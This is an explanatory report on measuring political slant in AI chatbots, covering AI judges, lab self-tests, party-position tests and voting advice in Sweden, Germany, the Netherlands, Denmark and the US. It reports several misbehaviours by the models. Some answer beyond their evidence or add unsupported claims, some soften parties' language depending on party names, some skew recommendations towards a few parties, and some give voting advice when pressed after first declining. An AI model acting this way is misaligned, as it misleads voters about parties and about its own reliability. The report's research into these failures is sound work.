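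DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated 25% neutral. All the judges had the same definition of neutrality, so they mainly differed in how strictly they applied it. Agreement among them was low (alpha = 0.403), similar to the experts' agreement on false claims in NewsBench. An auditor who relied on one judge could have reported that most of the articles were biased or that few were, depending on the judge.

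The judges agreed much more on the comparison. All four, including Grok, which had written Grokipedia, found more bias in Grokipedia. Their ratings of an article were within one point of each other 88% of the time. AI judges may therefore be more useful for deciding which of two systems is more slanted than for estimating how many answers are slanted. However, Vlahos and colleagues did not compare the ratings with human ones, and the four judges could share a bias.

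Language models may share a bias towards classifying neutral text as left-wing. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. They also recognised 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones.

Even a modest error of this kind can create an apparent slant. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 neutral answers, 10 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning. If the judge labels 15% of the neutral answers as left-leaning and makes no other errors, the results will show 22 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones, so a balanced chatbot will appear to lean left by more than two to one. An auditor can check for this problem by giving the judge texts that people from both parties have rated as neutral.

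### What a laboratory's test of its own model can show

A company is well placed to test whether its new model is more or less biased than its last one, because it can give both models the same prompts and use the same grader before release. OpenAI made this kind of comparison between GPT-5 and older models. A grader that is too strict or too lenient matters less when it treats both models alike.

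When a company chooses a definition of neutrality, trains its model to meet it, and then tests the model against it, a high score shows that the training worked by that definition. The score is weaker evidence that the model is neutral in general. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude during training for answers that reveal neither a liberal nor a conservative identity, and then measures even-handedness. People who prefer another standard may still find Claude's answers slanted, even if it scores well.

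Training can also raise such a score quickly. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding balanced and helpful answers. Its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%, above every leading model they tested. The training prompts were quite different from Anthropic's, so the model had not simply memorised the test. The test probably covers a fairly narrow skill, since it would be surprising if so little training had made a small model the fairest source of political information.

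Comparisons with rival models need particular care because Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that included instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. The company disclosed this and acknowledged that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. Gemini and Grok still scored slightly higher than Claude, which makes it less likely that Anthropic designed the comparison to favor Claude.

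Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so Phan and colleagues could run the test without Anthropic's help. Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's estimate of how often ChatGPT's everyday answers show bias, because it comes from private conversations. OpenAI could let independent researchers grade a sample of those conversations with the users' personal details removed.

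## Party positions and voting advice

Most measures of slant place an answer on a left-right scale. This works fairly well in the United States, where two parties win nearly every seat, but less well in Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament. A Swedish voter may ask a chatbot where the Centre Party stands on nuclear power, request an article about wolf hunting, or describe their own views and ask which party to vote for.

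Describing party positions, writing articles and giving voting advice are judged by different standards. A description of a party's position is right or wrong, but an article can favour one side without containing an error. Voting advice is good if no other party fits the voter better. A chatbot could describe all eight parties correctly and still recommend the same two to nearly everyone, including voters whom another party fits better.

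### Eight parties on one line

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) lists where the Swedish parties stood on introducing a third legal gender. The Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party were strongly in favour. The Liberals were mildly against. The Social Democrats, who lead the left bloc, were strongly against, as were the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the nationalist Sweden Democrats. An essay in favour of the proposal therefore contradicts the position of the largest party of the left, even though the essay might count as left-wing.

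Averaging a party's positions across issues can hide disagreements between parties. A party that wants high taxes and little immigration can end up in the middle of the scale, next to one that wants low taxes and a lot of immigration, although the two disagree on both issues.

Voting advice questionnaires give auditors a better reference. Before an election, organisers record each party's position on a list of statements. Voters respond to the same statements, and a formula ranks the parties by how closely they agree with the voter. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat had 38 statements in 2025, and the Dutch StemWijzer has 30. In Sweden, such questionnaires are among the main tools people use to decide how to vote, according to The Local's *Nine in ten Swedes believe AI generated fake images will influence election* (2026).

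The questionnaires are not perfectly neutral, because someone has to choose the statements and the formula. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss platform Smartvote, in which seemingly small changes to the questions, the weights or the distance measure could substantially change the recommendations. Candidates can also adjust their answers to match with more voters.

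### Reporting what a party stands for

Polistemics (Peters and colleagues) tested whether a model can report a party's position when given the relevant text. The test used the explanations that seven German and eight Dutch parties had given for their positions before the 2025 elections. A language model rewrote each explanation as a paragraph of four to six sentences, for a total of 485 paragraphs. The tested model received a paragraph along with a question, such as what the CDU/CSU's position was on continuing military support for Ukraine. Because the model already had the text, a bad search could not cause an error.

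GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash answered through an API between 20 May and 5 June 2026. The researchers then repeated the test with worse evidence:

| What the model received | Average score, German parties |
|---|---|
| A clear paragraph | 97% |
| The same paragraph among four irrelevant ones | Within a point of 97% |
| A paragraph giving the party an opponent's position | Within a point of 97% |
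| No paragraph | 86% |
| A paragraph that never reveals the position | 85% |
| Two paragraphs that contradict each other | 80% |

The 97% is the average of the pass rates for three groups of yes-or-no questions about each answer, not the share of positions that the models reported correctly. The groups cover faithfulness (whether the answer matches the text), impartiality (whether it praises, criticises or rewords the position unfairly) and calibration (whether it is as certain as the text allows). Three AI judges answered each question, and the majority decided.

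When the paragraph is clear, the judges ask two questions about faithfulness. An answer that reversed the party's position but got everything else right could still pass one of them, scoring 50% on faithfulness and 100% on both impartiality and calibration. Its average would be 83%, even though it would leave a voter believing the opposite of the truth.

In the third row of the table, a model passed if it faithfully reported the position in the text, even though the researchers had replaced the party's real position with another party's. The result is less reassuring than it looks, because a chatbot that does this would also repeat a misleading page found in its search.

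When there was no paragraph, the judges scored only calibration. GPT-5.4 always declined to answer and scored 100%. Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74%. Both usually said that they had no evidence, but often answered from their training anyway. Of those answers, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. The test still penalised them because it measures whether a model stays within its evidence. A voter who just wants to know the party's position might prefer Claude's approach, though its answers could be outdated if the party has changed its position.

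More worryingly, when a paragraph was vague, the models told the user so in only 61% of cases, and about a quarter of the answers added claims that the text did not contain. Given two contradictory paragraphs about a German party, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the position in the first. Claude mentioned both positions but didn't fully cover either. The preference for the first paragraph did not appear in the Dutch test. Scores there were generally higher, but the models ranked in the same order.

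Real searches are less controlled than any of these conditions. Peters and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots looked up party positions themselves, and 25–54% of their answers deviated from the official positions.

### Softened language and hidden names

The models seldom praised or criticised a party, but they toned down the parties' language. GPT-5.4 did so most in the German test, where the language of the far-right AfD lost the most intensity and that of the centre-left SPD lost the least. A voter who reads only the softened versions may think the parties are closer together than they are.

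To test whether party names affected the model's output, the researchers replaced them with labels such as "Party A" and left the rest of the text unchanged. GPT-5.4 then softened the German parties' language less, and the AfD's score improved most. So its output had depended partly on the party's name and not only on the text. Hiding the names had little effect on the other scores when the evidence was clear.

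It is uncertain how much the models softened the paragraphs, because the judges agreed less on this question than on the others about impartiality, and nobody checked their verdicts against human ones. The rewriting also made the parties sound more forceful. It roughly doubled the density of words such as "absolutely" and "massive" in German and more than doubled it in Dutch. A model that toned down a rewritten paragraph may therefore have come closer to the party's original text. The differences between parties are more reliable, because they persisted among paragraphs that the rewriting had lengthened by similar amounts.

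Softening barely affects the overall score. Only one of the five questions about impartiality covers it, so a model that softened every answer but made no other mistake would still score 93%.

### Writing about Swedish issues

The Swedish study, led by Chalmers University of Technology, examines text that users ask chatbots to write. Bruinsma and colleagues took 97 proposals from three voting advice questionnaires and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks from IssueBench, such as speeches, essays and social media captions, translated into Swedish. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, following IssueBench's wordings. Between 30 July and 12 August 2026, they sent all 24,717 prompts to each of six models through an API, making 148,302 requests in total.

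Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each text into one of six categories: only for the proposal, mostly for it, balanced or unclear, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. The first five count as +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, and a model's position on an issue is its average score over the 77 tasks. The researchers then measured how far this average was from each party's position, which the questionnaires record as −2, −1, +1 or +2. To check the sorting, they have prepared a sample of 540 texts for two people to label, but the check is not yet complete.

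The table gives the average distance over the 97 proposals for three of the models and five of the parties, listed from left to right. DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had results similar to Claude's.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
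| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma concludes that the models don't support any party but often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

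Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22, compared with −0.03 for the other five models. Part of that gap may come from a general tendency to argue for whatever the prompt proposes. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour on 50 of the 107 issues, while GPT did so on two. But this tendency can't explain the results on gender. Grok leaned against a third legal gender (−0.46) where the others leaned in favour (+0.83), and it supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act much more strongly than they did.

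### Why the middle isn't neutral

An average score near zero can come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts that cancel out. In 77 attempts on the third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 37 against and 25 balanced ones, and refused three times. The average is only mildly negative, but two-thirds of the texts Grok wrote took a side, so someone who asked for a single essay would probably have received a one-sided one.

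The distance measure also places balanced texts closest to whichever party answers "strongly" least often. Parties never score zero on a proposal, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be at least one point from every party on every proposal. If one party answered "strongly" on 40 of the 97 proposals and another on 80, the model would be 1.41 points from the first and 1.82 from the second, though it shares no views with either. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, so its distances may reflect how emphatic the parties are more than which party its texts resemble.

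The prompts were also slanted, so some of the models' apparent stance was already in the question, as with the templates that Chalkidis tested. The paper's English example of a neutral request is for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is only one side of the case. The proposals include both adopting the euro and leaving the EU, and no model wrote mostly against either.

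The political centre differs between countries. Röttger and colleagues found that models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on a set of American issues, while similar models were near the centre of Swedish politics. The Swedish researchers suggest that Sweden's politics are generally further left. If so, the same essay on welfare could be centrist in Sweden but left-wing in the United States.

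### Checking a recommendation

To grade voting advice, an auditor needs to know which party fits the voter best. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, calculate this with a formula similar to the Wahl-O-Mat's:

fit = −Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢ is the party's, and wᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. A perfect fit is zero.

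This example uses an invented voter and three invented parties. Positions run from 1 to 11, where 11 means the most restrictive immigration policy, the highest taxes and services, or the strongest preference for growth over climate policy. The importance of each issue runs from 1 to 5.

| Issue | Voter | Importance | Conservatives | Centrists | Nationalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
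| Taxes and services | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Climate | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Fit | | | −10 | −17 | −25 |

The Conservatives are the correct match. A chatbot that recommends the Nationalists has accounted for the voter's wish for less immigration but has picked the worst match of the three parties. The correct answer depends, however, on how the formula weights the issues. If every issue counted equally, the fits would be −5, −4 and −8, and the Centrists would be the best match.

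An auditor who tests a chatbot on many voters can compare each recommendation with the party that voter matches, or compare how often each party is recommended with how often it should be. The totals alone can mislead. If ten voters match the Conservatives and ten match the Centrists, a chatbot that swaps the two groups will recommend each party the correct number of times, even though every recommendation is wrong.

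### German voters

Atkinson and Saproza applied the formula to 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash only each voter's views on immigration, taxes and climate, and how much the voter cared about each issue. They used experts' ratings of seven parties to determine the correct match.

Gemini picked the best match for just under 70% of the voters. It recommended the AfD to 29% of them, whereas the formula matched about 19% with the party, and it recommended the left-wing Die Linke to 2% instead of 5%. Most of its wrong picks were parties on the same side of politics as the best match. The extra AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to voters whose best match was the CDU/CSU or the FDP.

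For just over half of the voters, Gemini's choice fitted their views better than the party they had actually voted for, and for about 12% it fitted worse. The gain was largest among people with little interest in politics or little formal education. However, some gain was almost guaranteed because the measure counts only the three issues Gemini was given, while voters also care about pensions, Ukraine and whether they trust the candidate. It would be fairer to score both choices on issues Gemini was not given.

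### Dutch and Danish parties

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat before the election of 29 October 2025. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. It compared the results with those of StemWijzer and a second questionnaire, Kieskompas. Because each party had the same number of profiles, good advice should have been spread roughly evenly among the parties.

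More than 56% of the chatbots' voting recommendations went to two parties. Geert Wilders's far-right PVV received about 30% and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). For one chatbot, the two parties' combined share was over 80%. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) adds that the chatbots almost never put the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA, SGP or DENK first, even for a profile that exactly matched the party's views.

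These shares imply a minimum error rate. Voters had elected 15 parties to that parliament in 2023. If the test covered all of them and each profile's best match was its own party, any two parties together should have received 13% of the recommendations. The PVV and GroenLinks–PvdA received 56%, so at least 43% of the recommendations must have been wrong. The real figure would be higher if the chatbots also mixed up other parties.

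Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggests that a chatbot picks whichever party seems a safe choice for the voter's side of politics. Fame would explain why the chatbots most often recommended the two parties leading the forecasts. It would not explain why they recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. The models may instead have a wrong or outdated picture of the parties. An auditor could test the two explanations by giving the chatbots the correct positions, first with the parties' real names and then with labels such as "Party A". If the same parties still dominated under their real names but not under the labels, the names would be causing the skew.

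In Danish tests, models' own answers to a political questionnaire didn't predict their voting advice. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen press release on a 2026 research brief, describes tests in February and March of models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. The models' own answers to a candidate questionnaire placed them in the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative. When asked to advise invented voters based on real candidates' answers, the models recommended three other parties disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance.

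Some of the Danish models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The press release doesn't give the number of profiles per party, so it may have been correct for some parties to come first more often than others. But that can hardly explain why a party as large as Venstre never did.

### American voters with no clear match

Zilinsky (2026), in *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models*, asked 12 models whether a described voter should choose a Democrat or a Republican, varying which party was named first. The models gave unbiased advice to voters who called themselves liberal on both social and economic questions, or conservative on both. The results were more interesting for voters who fitted neither party well.

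| Voter | Advised to vote Democratic | Advised to vote Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with each party on some things | 42% | 34% |
| Agrees with neither party | 27.9% | 15.1% |

The voters in the second group had said nothing about their policy views, so no formula could have picked a party for them. The best answer was arguably to ask a question back, and 57% of the replies avoided naming a party. The rest recommended Democrats nearly twice as often as Republicans. Eight models had a significant lean for this group. Six leaned towards the Democrats, while those from xAI and DeepSeek tended to recommend Republicans.

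Zilinsky's prompts named both parties and asked for a choice, which probably made recommendations more common than they are in ordinary use. In the Princeton audit of personal accounts, outright endorsements were extremely rare. Zilinsky's percentages also weight every model equally, regardless of how many people use it.

### Refusing to advise, or advising with stated limits

The Dutch authority wants companies to stop chatbots from giving voting advice, just as they block instructions for making weapons. Its best argument is that users can't detect the bias. A CDA supporter who is advised to vote for the PVV sees a plausible reason for it and can't compare it with the other parties' scores. Dutch voters would also lose little if chatbots refused, since StemWijzer is free and shows how well every party matches.

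This matters more for people who would never use a voting advice questionnaire such as StemWijzer. Atkinson and Saproza point out that users of these questionnaires tend to be young, educated and already interested in politics, while chatbots reach a wider public. Demand for AI voting advice is modest so far, though. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a Dutch survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 and 5.9% of those aged 55 and over said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice.

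Refusals to give voting advice also have to hold when users press for an answer. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when asked explicitly, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually gave a recommendation when pressed. A chatbot that first declines and then gives advice may make that advice seem more considered than it is.

A warning that the advice may be biased does little to help voters. A German voter wouldn't learn from it that Gemini recommends the AfD 50% more often than it should, and even a voter who knew this couldn't tell whether their own recommendation was wrong. Useful disclosure would show the party positions the chatbot relied on, their sources and dates, and the score for every party, so that voters could find any mistakes.

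Some purpose-built tools already work partly this way. Wahl.chat, which researchers launched before Germany's 2025 election, answers questions about parties from their manifestos and tells users when a manifesto doesn't cover the point. The chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) first invited open questions about the 2024 European election, then asked the user to respond to ten policy proposals with yes, no or maybe. Purpose-built tools can still be unreliable. A paper from the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch lower house, cites a news report of a voting aid that recommended parties that weren't standing.

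The authority also wants AI systems that give voting advice to meet the EU's requirements for high-risk AI, such as accuracy and consistency. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, according to The National Law Review (July 2026).

On the present evidence, a general chatbot shouldn't recommend one party based on its own impression of the voter. It can still give most of the useful help by explaining the issues, setting out the parties' positions with links, and using a published formula to rank the parties if the voter asks. This is easiest in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands, where the parties' answers are already public. In an American primary, a chatbot may have to assemble the positions from campaign sites and local news, and if it misses a candidate, it can't recommend that candidate to any voter.
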